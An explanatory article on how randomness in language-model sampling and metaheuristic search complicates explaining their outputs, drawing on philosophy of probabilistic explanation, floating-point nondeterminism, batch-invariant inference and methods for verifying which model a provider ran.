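# Explaining AI systems that use randomness: large language models and randomised search algorithms

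## Where does chance enter language models and randomised search?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that tries to show people why a computer system produced a particular output. Most of its methods assume that the same input always leads to the same output. That assumption fails for two widely used families of systems, large language models and metaheuristics. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by picking each word, or piece of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities. Metaheuristics are general search procedures for optimisation problems too large to solve exactly, such as routing a fleet of vehicles or laying out a factory. They usually look for good solutions by making random changes and keeping some of them, with no guarantee of finding the best one.

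Language models and randomised search algorithms are both stochastic systems, meaning that their output depends on random draws as well as on the input. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, define a stochastic system as a function of an input x and a sequence of random numbers u. The same x can produce different outputs when u changes, and the probabilities of these outputs form the output distribution. A deterministic program is the special case in which u is empty. Suzuki and Wang had language models and image generators in mind, but the definition also fits search algorithms. A run is one complete execution with a particular u.

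### One step of text generation

A language model handles text as tokens: words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. To extend a text, the model passes everything written so far through its network and computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

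p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or provider sets.

Take the unfinished sentence "Billy woke up in a", which comes from Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. Suppose, to keep the sums small, that only three tokens could follow: "hotel" with score 2, "spaceship" with score 1 and "hole" with score 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the middle row below. (Rounding keeps the other rows from adding up to exactly 1.)

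| Temperature | hotel (2) | spaceship (1) | hole (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The scores are the same in every row. A low temperature widens the gaps between them, so the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability, while a high temperature narrows the gaps and makes lower-scoring tokens more likely. A token that scores d below another has exp(-d/T) times the other's probability, where T is the temperature.

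Under controlled conditions, the network computes the same scores every time it processes the same text. Chance first enters with sampling, the random draw of one token according to these probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, pictures sampling as throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The model's knowledge of language affects the lengths of the pieces but not where the dart lands. At temperature 1, "hotel" covers 0 to 0.67, "spaceship" covers 0.67 to 0.91, and "hole" covers the rest. A random number of 0.40 yields "hotel" and 0.75 yields "spaceship". At temperature 0.5, the same number, 0.75, would yield "hotel", whose piece then reaches 0.87.

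Temperature zero needs special treatment because the formula would divide by zero. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that software usually skips the draw at this setting and takes the highest-scoring token, a procedure called greedy decoding (though a commercial service may still return different texts). Greedy text tends to be flat and to fall into loops. Drawing from the full vocabulary, on the other hand, can select implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ calculates that if these tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after it builds on that error. Providers therefore commonly exclude the least likely tokens before the draw, for instance by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9 or 0.95.

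The random numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that appear random. The seed fixes every draw that follows. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with two identical copies of a model, given the same text and the same seed. Both copies compute the same probabilities and receive the same random number, so they pick the same token. Their texts and the states of their generators still match after that, so they pick the same next token too, and so on. A sampled text is therefore repeatable in principle, provided that one controls the whole computation as well as the seed.

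### How one draw changes the rest

The drawn token joins the text, and the model processes the longer text to score the next token, so one draw can affect all later ones. Suppose one run continues "Billy woke up in a" with "hotel" and another with "spaceship". The model then gives high scores to words that fit a hotel in the first run and a spaceship in the second. The two runs draw from different probabilities at every later step, so even the same random numbers need not make their text match again. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 10^94 possible continuations of 20 tokens. Even if the top token had probability 0.67 at each of ten steps, fewer than 2 runs in 100 would take it every time.

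Bigelow and colleagues looked for such forks in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. At each token in a finished answer, they substituted the likely alternatives and had the model complete the text 30 times from each. For one question about an American actress, the most frequent final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". From then on, almost every completion ended with the wrong actress, Mia Sara. Some forks occurred at tokens as minor as an opening bracket.

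Not every token choice has much effect on the final answer. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 200 completions per alternative token, and up to 1,000 for two of the questions. Most of the variation from one position to the next disappeared, because it had come from drawing too few completions. Over long stretches of text, the choice of token hardly changed the distribution of final answers, but at a few points it changed it sharply. The evidence covers multiple-choice questions and two fairly small models of 8 billion parameters, so it is still uncertain how often such points occur in long, open-ended texts.

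Chance has greater consequences when software acts on a model's text. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent whose model writes commands for other programs. Depending on the random draw, the model may write a command to look up the order or one to pass the case to a human.

### Search by random variation

Metaheuristics use chance for another reason, which is to escape local optima. Hill climbing, the simplest search method, starts from one solution, moves to a neighbouring solution if it is better, and stops when no neighbour is better. It is quick, but it gets stuck at the first local optimum it reaches, even if a better solution is nearby. *Explanation in Bio-inspired Computing*, by Drechsler, Plump and Berger, gives escaping local optima as the main reason for adding randomness.

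Simulated annealing holds one current solution and proposes a random neighbour. If the neighbour is better, the algorithm moves there. If it is worse by an amount d, the algorithm still moves there with probability exp(-d/T). T is again a temperature, and the same expression gives the ratio of two tokens' probabilities in a language model, but here T falls during the run. With d = 2, the probability of accepting the worse solution is 0.61 early in a run, when T = 4, and 0.02 late in the run, when T = 0.5. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the worse solution if the number is below that probability. A draw of 0.30 would therefore lead it to accept the worse solution early in the run and reject it late in the run.

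An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of solutions at once. Benecke (2026) describes its cycle in *Exploring the Population Dynamics of Evolutionary Algorithms using Gene Heritage*. As a toy example, let a solution be a string of six bits and its quality, or fitness, be the number of ones in it.

1. *Initial population.* The algorithm usually fills the first generation with random strings. Say that two of them are 100101, with fitness 3, and 111001, with fitness 4.
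2. *Selection.* It chooses parents, favouring the fitter ones. In the common tournament method it picks a few strings at random and takes the best of them. Suppose that it chooses these two.
3. *Recombination.* It cuts both parents at a random point and swaps the ends. A cut after the second bit gives 101001 and 110101.
4. *Mutation.* It flips bits at random, often at a rate that changes each child in one place on average. If the third bit of the second child flips, 110101 becomes 111101, with fitness 5.
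5. *Survival.* It computes the children's fitness and decides who stays. Some versions keep the best of parents and children together, others choose among the children only. If the algorithm keeps the best two of these four strings, 111101 and 111001 go on to the next round.

The cycle repeats until it meets a stopping rule, typically a fixed number of generations. The steps that use chance, such as mutation and recombination, are called randomised operators. Drechsler and colleagues point out that operators differ in how much randomness they add. Copying a solution unchanged adds none. Recombination adds a little, because the children can contain only what the parents had. Mutation adds much more, because flipping one bit can move a solution to a distant part of the search space.

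In this small example, recombination alone would have produced 111101 if the cut had fallen after the third bit. Someone trying to explain the result therefore cannot tell from the string alone how it was produced. Drechsler and colleagues note that a single run does not show whether the result was a lucky hit or something the algorithm would find nearly every time.

Particle swarm optimisation, another population method, moves a swarm of candidate solutions through the search space. It pulls each candidate towards the best position that candidate has visited and the best the swarm has found, and weights each pull randomly.

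### Chance before and after the run

The draws described so far all happen while the system runs, but chance also affects a language model's training. Developers adjust the parameters using small random batches of text, because computing each adjustment from the entire collection would take too much computation, and different batches lead to different parameters. To isolate this effect, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a language model to sort texts into two classes, changing only the seed. They then compared copies of equal accuracy on texts that all of them labelled alike, using an explanation method that scores each word's contribution and is not itself random. When a single first name decided the class, the copies' explanations agreed almost perfectly. For a class defined by the absence of that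 name, the average correlation between one copy's explanation and the mean of the others fell to around 0.7. The copies produced the same labels through different internals, so their explanations could differ without any of them being wrong.

Chance can also enter through the explanation method. SHAP, a popular method, scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Exact scores usually take too much computation, so the software estimates them from random samples. With 16 input features, for example, the exact score of one feature requires 32,768 combinations of the others. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a classifier turns down. In the first run of SHAP, the main factors are the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run, on the same trained model and the same application, they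 are savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. This disagreement is harder to excuse than the one between retrained copies, because both runs explain the same decision by the same model.

The main source of chance varies from case to case. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model usually caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer on small datasets, and usually less on large ones. In the online-course experiments in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), which used a different type of explanation, the training seed made a large difference and the explainer's seed a minor one. Finding out why an explanation is unstable requires holding one seed fixed and varying the other.

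### Faithful and plausible

The loan applicant would probably have found either list convincing. Much of the research depends on the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that it may or may not be correct. A faithful explanation correctly states what produced the output. Suppose the model in the earlier example writes "spaceship". "The opening sounded like science fiction" is a plausible explanation. A faithful one would have to mention that "hotel" was almost three times as likely and that the random number was 0.75.

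Faithfulness is also hard to check for language models. Nobody can directly observe how the network arrived at its scores, so researchers rely on indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results of those tests can vary across tasks and models.

Language models and search algorithms are hard to explain for nearly opposite reasons. A language model makes about 500 random draws to produce a text of 500 tokens, and a program can easily record every one. The hard part is understanding how billions of parameters turn a text into scores at each step. In an evolutionary algorithm, as Benecke observes, we know exactly how each component works, and a person can usually read and check the result, such as a delivery route. But a population of 200 over 1,000 generations makes 200,000 solutions, each descended from others by selections,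 cuts and flips. These are too many steps for anyone to follow, although each is simple enough to work through with pencil and paper.

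## What can count as an explanation of an outcome that chance helped produce?

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model writes a short report that ends with a recommendation. In 100 runs on one woman's application, it recommends rejection 70 times and approval 30 times. For the actual decision, the bank runs the model once more, and that run recommends approval. What explains that recommendation?

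In this simplified example, one word decides the outcome. The applicant has held her job for 14 months. Every report contains the words "Fourteen months in the same job is", after which the model gives "short" a probability of 0.7 and "solid" a probability of 0.3. The report always ends in rejection after "short" and in approval after "solid". In the run that counted, the random number was 0.82, which falls in the range assigned to "solid", from 0.70 to 1.

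The question "why did the model approve?" can now mean several things.

| Question | Answer in the example | Same answer if the run had ended in rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| Why is rejection 70% likely? (the output distribution) | From this application, the model's parameters compute a score for "short" that is 0.85 higher than the score for "solid" | Yes |
| Why did this run end in approval? (the draw) | The random number was 0.82, and anything above 0.70 gives "solid" | No |
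| How did the run unfold? (the process) | The model wrote "solid", went on to describe a steady income and recommended approval | Only up to that word |

Nobody needs to separate these questions for a deterministic system. Suppose a scorecard rejects everyone with less than two years in the same job. That rule explains why all such applicants fail and why this one failed, and it is the only step in the process. With the language model, the applicant's savings may help to explain why approval was as likely as 30 per cent. They don't explain why this run approved her, because they were also on the application in the 70 runs that ended in rejection. People used to deterministic systems easily miss this difference and say "it approved her because of her savings".

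The same habit makes tests of explanations unreliable. If someone deletes the savings from the application and runs the model once more, it will reject the application with probability 0.7 even if the savings have no influence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore warns against treating single runs as definitive evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Must the outcome have been probable?

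Philosophers of science studied this problem long before language models existed, using atoms and illnesses as examples. To apply their answers, we can suppose for now that the bank gets its random numbers from a device that counts radioactive decays, which are as good an example of pure chance as physics offers.

The philosopher Carl Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, treated an explanation as an argument with the event as its conclusion. For example, a metal lid stuck on a glass jar comes loose in hot water. The premises are general laws, such as that metal expands more than glass when heated, and particular facts, such as that the lid is metal and the water was hot. Together they imply that the lid loosens. If the law is statistical, the conclusion cannot follow with certainty, so Hempel's inductive-statistical model instead requires the law and the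 facts to make the event so probable that one could have expected it.

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, tests Hempel's model on infectious mononucleosis, a disease in which 99 per cent of patients develop swollen lymph glands. If a patient called Jones catches it, the model can use the 99 per cent figure to explain why his glands swell, but it offers no explanation if they do not. Suppose we also know that Jones has had the disease before without swelling, and that such patients have a 0.9 probability of avoiding swelling again. Hempel wanted the narrowest relevant class to which our present beliefs assign the case, so the model would now explain the absence of swelling but not its presence. Whether an explanation is acceptable therefore depends on what we happen to know, which Railton found as troubling as the demand for high probability.

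Hempel's model gives odd results for the bank. Seventy per cent is far from near-certainty, so even the rejections are doubtful cases, and the approval has no explanation under the model. The exact wording of almost any long text that a language model samples also has no explanation, because each particular sequence of several hundred tokens is extremely improbable.

Richard Jeffrey, whom Railton quotes, replied that what we understand in such cases is the process, and that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". The explanation is that the process is random and follows a certain law. Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that we can treat them as certain, for which he accepted Hempel's arguments. Railton saw no ground for the exception. He imagined a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's view, we can explain why the wheel halted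 on red but not why it halted on black, although the mechanism is the same. Nor, on this view, can we explain why it halted at a particular red stop, since that had a probability of only 1 per cent.

Wesley Salmon also dropped the requirement of high probability and asked for relevance instead. On his account, a fact helps to explain an outcome if it raises or lowers the outcome's probability. His best-known example is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The law that nobody who takes the pills becomes pregnant makes the result certain, but the pills made no difference to him. Similarly, if the model would reject the application in 70 per cent of runs whatever the applicant's postcode, her postcode does not help to explain the result, even if someone includes it in an argument for that result.

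Railton added that a factor's relevance depends on whether it enters into the probabilities themselves, not into the statistics they happen to produce. Two batches of 100 runs on the same application would differ by about five rejections on average. A fall from 70 rejections to 65 after a change of postcode would therefore be little evidence that postcode affects the probability of rejection.

### Explaining by a law of chance

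Railton's own account keeps Hempel's deductive argument but changes its conclusion. The argument no longer has to show that the event happened, only that it had a certain probability. His example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle. Such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so a decay in any short interval is almost impossibly unlikely, but physicists can explain it all the same. In the loan example his steps would look like this:

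1. From the model's parameters and the sampling rule, derive a law: every run on this application has a probability of 0.3 of ending in approval.
2. Establish that this was such a run.
3. Conclude that this run had a probability of 0.3 of ending in approval.
4. Add that it did end in approval.

The premises do not imply the last step, so it is not part of the argument. Railton wrote that to ask for more is to ask for "chances without chance". An explanation must also state exactly which outcome the probability applies to. The 0.3 is the probability of approval in general, and the probability of a report with one particular wording is far smaller.

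The first step is difficult for language models. A falling barometer lets us forecast bad weather but does not explain it. Railton argued that even the law that bad weather follows low pressure explains it poorly until someone describes how the pressure affects the weather. A count of 70 rejections in 100 runs has the same limitation as the barometer. The bank can use it to forecast the next hundred runs without knowing why the figure is 70 and not 20. The computer carries out the full derivation from the parameters in every run, but that derivation is far too long for anyone to follow.

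Single steps of a search algorithm fit Railton's account much better. When simulated annealing moves to a worse solution, its acceptance rule is the probabilistic law that Railton's account requires. The explanation then leaves out only why the random number fell below the probability the rule gives.

### Why approval and not rejection?

In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, meaning all the earlier events on which it depended. The history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and the building of the road. No explanation covers all of this history, so every explanation is partial, though some are fuller than others. On this view, partial knowledge of a language model can still explain its output. Someone who finds out that the 14 months matter and the postcode does not has explained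 part of the 70 per cent, even if the rest stays obscure.

Chance events have causal histories too, because earlier events affect how probable they are. So the question "why did the model approve?" has answers. "Why this rather than that?" is harder to answer, because a good answer must cite something that would not have been in the causal history of the alternative. For example, Lewis once visited Melbourne rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy, cool weather and trains was also part of the causal history, but it would have been part of it wherever he had gone.

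The applicant's savings are like Lewis's taste for trains, because they belong to the history of the approval and would also have belonged to the history of a rejection. The word "solid" and the number 0.82 behind it do distinguish the two histories, but we can then ask why the number was 0.82 rather than, say, 0.41. If it came from a radioactive source, the histories of the two numbers would be identical up to the draw. Lewis concluded that in such a case nothing explains why one outcome occurred rather than the other, whether the one that occurred had a probability of 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

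The applicant can still be given an answer. Lewis counted negative information as explanatory. If someone asks why a CIA agent was present when a statesman dropped dead, "just coincidence" is informative because it rules out a plot. Similarly, telling the applicant that nothing on her form made the difference this time rules out many things that she or her lawyer might suspect. Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, was less satisfied with this solution and argued that a chance event can have a substantial explanation and still, in a sense, happen for no reason. The disagreement matters little in practice for the loan, because on either view nobody should present the savings as the reason why it was approved rather than refused.

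### The argument that nothing is left to chance

Real systems rarely get their random numbers from radioactive decay. With a pseudo-random generator, once the seed and the rest of the computation are fixed, the generator had to return 0.82, the model had to write "solid" and the report had to end in approval. This case is like the jar lid in hot water, and Hempel's original model fits it without mentioning probability. On this view, a full causal explanation always exists, and the accounts of chance above address a problem that does not arise for computers.

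Railton's text supports the objection, because he restricted his account to truly indeterministic processes and explicitly excluded "pseudo-random" ones. If a hidden initial condition settled in advance which patients' glands will swell, the figure of 99 per cent would be a measure of how common that condition is, not a law. A seed is a hidden condition of this kind. Some seeds lead to approval and others to rejection, and the 70 per cent is the share that lead to rejection. Lewis's conclusion also no longer follows, because the histories of approval and rejection differ from the first moment, when the program receives different seeds.

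This is correct for a single draw. An engineer who wants to know why one particular run went wrong should ask for the seed and the log, which will give a complete answer if the run can be replayed. But the objection barely affects the explanation of the 70 per cent probability. The model's parameters assign "short" the range from 0 to 0.70, whether the number comes from an atom or from an algorithm. If the bank replaced its radioactive source with a pseudo-random generator, the explanation of why rejection is so likely would stay the same and would not include a seed.

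The answer "because the seed was 4711" is true but almost useless to the applicant. The seed has nothing to do with her income, debts or job, so she learns only that no fact about her decided between the two results. She would learn as much from "it was chance". The answer also doesn't generalise to other cases. If she corrects a spelling mistake in the application, the probabilities may shift and the same seed may lead to rejection.

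*Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps people predict what a model will do with related inputs, because the true causes of the model's behaviour are usually unknown. By this standard, a record of the seed and every later step is a weak explanation. It reproduces one run perfectly but hardly helps people predict what the model will do with the next applicant. The statement "The model usually treats 14 months in a job as short" is less precise, but it helps people predict how the model will treat thousands of other applications.

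### What the listener wants to know

Under European law, a complete account of a computation may not be an adequate explanation. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment, and she asked how the assessment had been made. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that she can understand. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a company cannot satisfy the ruling by handing over the algorithm or by describing every computational step. On that reading, a full causal account that starts from the random seed would not be enough, because it describes every step.

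Outside the courts, too, people seldom ask for mechanisms. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives the example of software that writes spreadsheet formulas on request. Its users need to know what the formula does and whether it is right, and an account of the language model behind it could confuse them. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) goes further, claiming that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make the answer sensible, not a trace of the network's activity. This standard is too weak for the bank, because the model can produce equally sensible reasons for rejecting the applicant and for approving her. Such reasons cannot show why it did one and not the other.

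In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start from counterfactual explanations, which cite a fact that, had it been different, would have led to a different output. They argue that a definition must also take into account how far the listener already believes each fact that the explanation could cite. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, as described in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, also makes an explanation relative to a person's epistemic state, which is roughly a set of causal models that the person considers possible, with a probability for each.

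In the loan example, different people would need different facts. The applicant knows she has been in her job for 14 months, but needs to be told that this makes the model more likely to reject her application. A loan officer who thinks the software always gives the same answer most needs to know that it would have rejected this application in 70 of 100 runs. The engineer who set up the sampling already knows that and would rather know at which word the run turned towards approval.

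Mahon and colleagues conclude that good explanations of language model outputs are hard to produce. The loan example shows how each half of such a definition can run into difficulty. The counterfactual half works well when a change in the input flips the output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses an applicant who would get her loan with 10,000 dollars more in her account. She will naturally assume that a larger sum would also work, and that the advice will still hold if other parts of her finances change in the meantime. With the bank's language model, 10,000 dollars more might raise the probability of approval from 30 to 55 per cent. The claim that she "would have got the loan" is then neither simply true nor simply false, and someone has to decide how large a shift must be to count as an explanation.

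Vague answers do not solve this problem. In an example from *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), Dana, who works at a clinic, asks a chat assistant what would change its advice to fast-track a patient. She suggests a normal blood test result, and the assistant replies that it depends on the overall picture. She wanted an effect she could rely on, but she can get at most a reliable probability from a system that samples its answers, and only if someone has measured it over many runs.

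The half that concerns the listener's beliefs is also difficult, because the applicant has no beliefs about most of the facts that one could cite. These include every line of the application, the bank's instructions to the model, each word drawn so far and billions of parameters. She is probably wrong about the role of chance, since few people expect a bank's software to answer differently on a second try. A useful reply might be, "The model recommends rejection for your application seven times out of ten, mainly because of your short time in the job, but this time the random draw led it to recommend approval." The bank can check the seven out of ten by running the model repeatedly, and the draw by looking in its log, but it would find it much harder to justify the claim that her short time in the job was the main reason.

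## Does fixing the seed or setting temperature to zero solve the problem?

The bank could try to remove chance from its loan assessments by using the same seed for every run on an application, or by setting the temperature to zero. Either should make the output repeatable, but neither does so reliably on most commercial services.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of how much a model's output varies at temperature zero. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the model names Feynman's birthplace, 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York"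 and 8 with "New York City".

### Why the scores change

The model made no random draws in this experiment, so its scores must have differed from run to run. The explanation starts with rounding, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238 and rounds that to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

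A language model's scores come from very long sums, so changing the order of addition changes them slightly. Graphics processors do this arithmetic on many cores at once, but Thinking Machines Lab found that the programs that compute the scores normally don't add the cores' results in order of arrival. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave the same result to the last bit. Many engineers had blamed the chips, thinking that each core adds its result to the total as soon as it finishes, which would make the order depend on which core is fastest.

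The order depends on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. This regroups the numbers, as in the example with the two fours.

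Batch size varies with the number of other people using the server. A user can neither see nor control that number, so for them server load is another source of chance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found in tests that batch size could change a result but the content of the other requests never did.

The changes in the scores are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, first one at a time and then at six per second. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, they usually had almost nothing in common, because the model was now continuing a different text.

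A fixed seed does not prevent this. At temperatures above zero, rounding slightly moves the boundaries between the tokens' ranges. The bank's draw of 0.82 was far enough from the boundary at 0.70 that it would have given "solid" anyway, but a draw that falls almost exactly on a boundary can select either token. A report several hundred tokens long has several hundred chances for this to happen. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, a page of its developer documentation, warns that longer responses are generally less repeatable even with a seed.

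### Batch-invariant arithmetic and its price

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. But the new kernels were slower in a test with a smaller Qwen3 model, where 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 55 seconds, or 42 after some improvements, compared with 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels.

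Developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on these kernels and reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Gond and colleagues found a much higher overhead in an unfavourable case. They had SGLang process 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. All 11 had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

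Their system generates text at full speed and then recomputes the latest tokens in groups of fixed size. If the two versions differ, it goes back to the last token on which they agree and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need repeatability skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to controlled sizes and reports 15 to 324 per cent more output than batch-invariant kernels allow. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and text generation, and its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. Slower generation is therefore unlikely to remain a good reason for doing without repeatable output.

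Reusing earlier computations can also change the answer, even when the batch size is fixed. Servers often store their computations for the beginning of a text, such as a long set of instructions, and reuse them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined requests sent one at a time, so that the batch size could not vary, and traced differences in the answers to this reuse. *Vosti* (2026) argues that the whole serving system must be deterministic, because perfect kernels cannot help if the software around them gives them different input.

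### Who could get repeatable output in 2026

By late 2026, anyone who ran an open-weight model on their own machines could get repeatable output on common hardware. vLLM is another widely used program for running models, and its documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes an optional mode for this on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. Its developers had tested the mode on models from more than a dozen families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, but still labelled it beta. The mode also works with a seed at temperature 0.7, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists sampling above temperature zero as a supported feature. The bank could therefore keep sampling and still repeat every run exactly.

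The large commercial services did not guarantee customers the same response every time. Microsoft promised only a "best effort" to return the same response when the seed was fixed, as did Google Cloud in *Content generation parameters*. OpenAI used the same phrase in *Create chat completion* and marked the seed setting as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic told developers to leave out the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2 and warned that some values produce an error.

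### Repeating a run of a search algorithm

A search algorithm is usually easier to repeat, because it tends to run on a machine where other users' requests don't affect the arithmetic. Recording the seed is still not enough, because the same seed gives a different series of draws in a different pseudo-random generator, so the record must also identify the generator. In *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete (2021) ask researchers to document the seeds, parameter settings, problem data, relevant hardware and exact versions of all software, including the compiler and operating system. A container, which packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, is a convenient way to preserve most of this.

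Exact replay requires recording more for a language model than for a randomised search algorithm. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* obtained identical results by fixing the chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and how the model was split across chips. Without batch-invariant kernels, a log for exact replay would need to include all of these as well as the prompt, sampling settings and seed.

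Two runs of a search with the same seed can still differ if timing affects them. López-Ibáñez and colleagues mention algorithms that stop after a certain running time. If one run gets through 1,000 generations in a minute and the next gets through 1,003, the second may return a better solution. Parallel computing causes a similar problem. Suppose eight processors compute the fitness of eight children, and the algorithm adds each child to the population as soon as its result arrives. The order of arrival then affects which parents the algorithm chooses next. To make such a run repeatable, the program must either log that order or wait for all eight results before it continues.

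López-Ibáñez and colleagues distinguish four ways of repeating a study:

| Type of study | Program | Seeds | Problems and settings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | original | original | original | Obtain exactly the same results |
| Reproducibility | original | new | original | Find out whether the results depended on particular seeds |
| Replicability | new | new | original | Find out whether they depended on the original program |
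| Generalisability | original or new | new | new | Find out whether the conclusion holds elsewhere |

They expect little from the first type, because rerunning the original program also reruns its bugs, and a conclusion that holds only for particular seeds has little value even if anyone can repeat it. They would also rather have old source code that no longer runs than a working program whose code nobody can read, because the purpose of reproducing a result is to understand how it came about. A language model under exact replay is much like that working program, since it gives the same result every time and nobody can read its parameters.

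### Checking that an output came from the declared model

Replay also lets outsiders check whether a provider ran the model it advertises. Companies that run other developers' models can save money by using a quantised version, which stores the parameters with fewer bits and may give worse answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the original model. Providers can also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

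Karvonen and colleagues designed a check that tolerates small rounding differences. It relies on a sampling method that many serving programs use instead of the dart described earlier. The program draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, the program picks each token with exactly the probability that the softmax formula gives.

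In the earlier example, "Billy woke up in a", the model gives scores of 2 to "hotel", 1 to "spaceship" and 0 to "hole". Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed yields the random numbers 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4. Adding these to the scores gives totals of 2.2, 2.5 and 0.4, so the model should write "spaceship". An inspector with the same model and seed can recompute these totals. If the provider's text says "hotel", the inspector will find that its total is 0.3 lower than that of "spaceship". Rounding that changes scores by only about 0.01 cannot explain this gap. Many gaps of this size suggest that the provider used another model or other settings.

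In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of the tokens from honest runs matched the inspector's exactly. The method could distinguish a model quantised to 4 bits from the original almost without error after 300 tokens. Small deviations were harder to detect when the provider and the inspector used different chips. With one Qwen3 model, the ordinary variation between two types of chip partly hid a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

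Other methods prove less or take longer. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores compact fingerprints of the numbers inside the network, which an inspector can compare with a rerun. Karvonen and colleagues object that these fingerprints don't show that the model wrote the text, because a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, feed it through the correct model and submit perfect fingerprints. Cryptographic proofs would give much stronger guarantees, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate from *TOPLOC* that a 2,000-token text from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

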